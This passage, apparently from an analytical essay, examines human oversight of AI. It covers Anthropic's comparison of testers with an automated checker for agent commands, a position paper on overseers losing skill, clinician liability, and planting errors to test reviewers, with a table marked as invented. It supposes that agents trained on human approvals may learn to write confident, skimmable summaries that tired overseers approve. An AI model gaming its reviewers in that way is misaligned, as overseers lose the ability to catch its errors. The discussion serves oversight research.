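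The automated checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that it had allowed. Using both would have blocked 943, hardly more than the checker alone.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most requests with the checker, which also lets its agent work for longer without interruption. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. The company doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the checker blocked in this experiment, so readers can't calculate how well either distinguished dangerous commands from harmless ones. If the testers approved harmless commands at the 97 percent rate of real users, their d′ would be about 0.8, meaning they had some ability to recognise danger but hardly ever refused a command.

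*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) argues that overseeing AI agents makes people worse at overseeing them. An agent's user has to pursue her own goal while judging actions that arrive faster than she can review them. She stops reading closely, loses track of what the agent is doing and, over months, loses the skill to step in. If developers train agents on her approvals, the agents may learn to write the confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people approve.

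This is a position paper, and it presents the training loop as a possibility. The tester experiment supports the claim about attention within a session, but it can't show whether skills decline over months. Mitchell and colleagues accept that better explanations are part of the solution but doubt that they will be enough, because using an explanation takes the same attention that the work has reduced.

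They recommend limiting what an agent may do without approval, grouping related actions for review, and making overseers take breaks and practise the work unaided. The automated checker partly fits this advice, since it leaves people fewer decisions to review. But Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so they will have to judge the most dangerous commands with less practice.

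### What physicians expect to happen to them

A doctor may accept an AI output she doubts because overriding it means more work and legal risk for her. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026), an analysis in the medical journal *The BMJ*, gives the example of a specialist who judges a cyst in a patient's thyroid to be harmless, while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to reassure the patient and write down her reasons, and she may be liable if the AI was right. The analysis concludes that relying on clinicians to review AI shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors and can't serve as a failsafe.

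The example shows how a clinician could have a low override rate even if she notices errors. The mock-juror experiments suggest that her fear is reasonable, since jurors were harsher on a radiologist who had dismissed a correct flag. But the shift in blame described in *The BMJ*'s analysis comes from making her the reviewer, and she would face it with or without an explanation.

*Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) describes a British project that simulated consultations about diabetes and childbirth. Doctors used six designs of AI tool, and actors played the patients. Some designs only presented information, while others recommended a treatment. Here too, the doctors and actors all expected the clinician to be liable whatever happened. If they are right, changing what the tool shows clinicians will do little to protect them from liability. But they were predicting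 what the law would do, and juries don't always assign all the liability to the nearest human, since one held Tesla partly liable for the Autopilot crash.

In the AMA's 2026 survey, American physicians ranked a clear liability framework as their highest regulatory priority, and 88 percent were concerned about losing skills (Pennic, 2026, *AMA Survey*). More than 80 percent used AI at work, up from 38 percent in 2023. Their most common uses were summarising research and writing documentation, so many of them may rarely have to decide whether to overrule an AI's diagnosis.

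### Planting errors to test the overseer

None of these studies compared overseers at work with and without an explanation. An organisation could make that comparison with a method from airport security, where software projects images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in agents' output in the same way. Such tests could supply the proof that Green wants from government agencies.

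A hospital could mix scans that its software previously got wrong into radiologists' normal work, with a safeguard to keep the resulting reports out of patients' records. It should use real mistakes and the explanations the software gave at the time, because staff who invented errors would also have to invent explanations, and could easily make them too obvious or too convincing. The hospital would show the explanations for only a random half of the scans.

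It should also add scans that the software got right. Suppose the test produces these invented results:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected (of 100) | 40 | 55 |
| Right outputs rejected (of 100) | 5 | 20 |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.4 | 1.0 |

The explanation made the radiologists more suspicious of all the software's outputs and somewhat worse at telling correct ones from incorrect ones. If the hospital counted only the errors caught, it would miss this and conclude that the explanation worked. If the software errs in 30 cases per 1,000, the radiologists would catch about 5 more errors with the explanation and reject about 145 more correct outputs. That might still be worthwhile for finding a brain haemorrhage, but a hospital could make its radiologists more suspicious without buying explanations.

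Planted errors can also make overseers look better than they are. If the software errs in one case in 200 and the hospital plants an error in one case in 50, radiologists will meet errors five times as often as before and may become more alert. They may also learn to recognise the planted cases. Someone attentive enough to catch an obvious error may still miss a subtle one. The coding testers did badly even though their planted command was clearly dangerous, so they would probably have done worse with a subtle one.

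Employers could use the results to blame overseers. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use such monitoring to judge individual performance, and suggest responding to missed errors with breaks, a change of task or retraining. The records would also be evidence of what the employer knew. If a hospital learns that its radiologists miss most planted errors and changes nothing, it will have trouble arguing that one of them should have caught the next real error.
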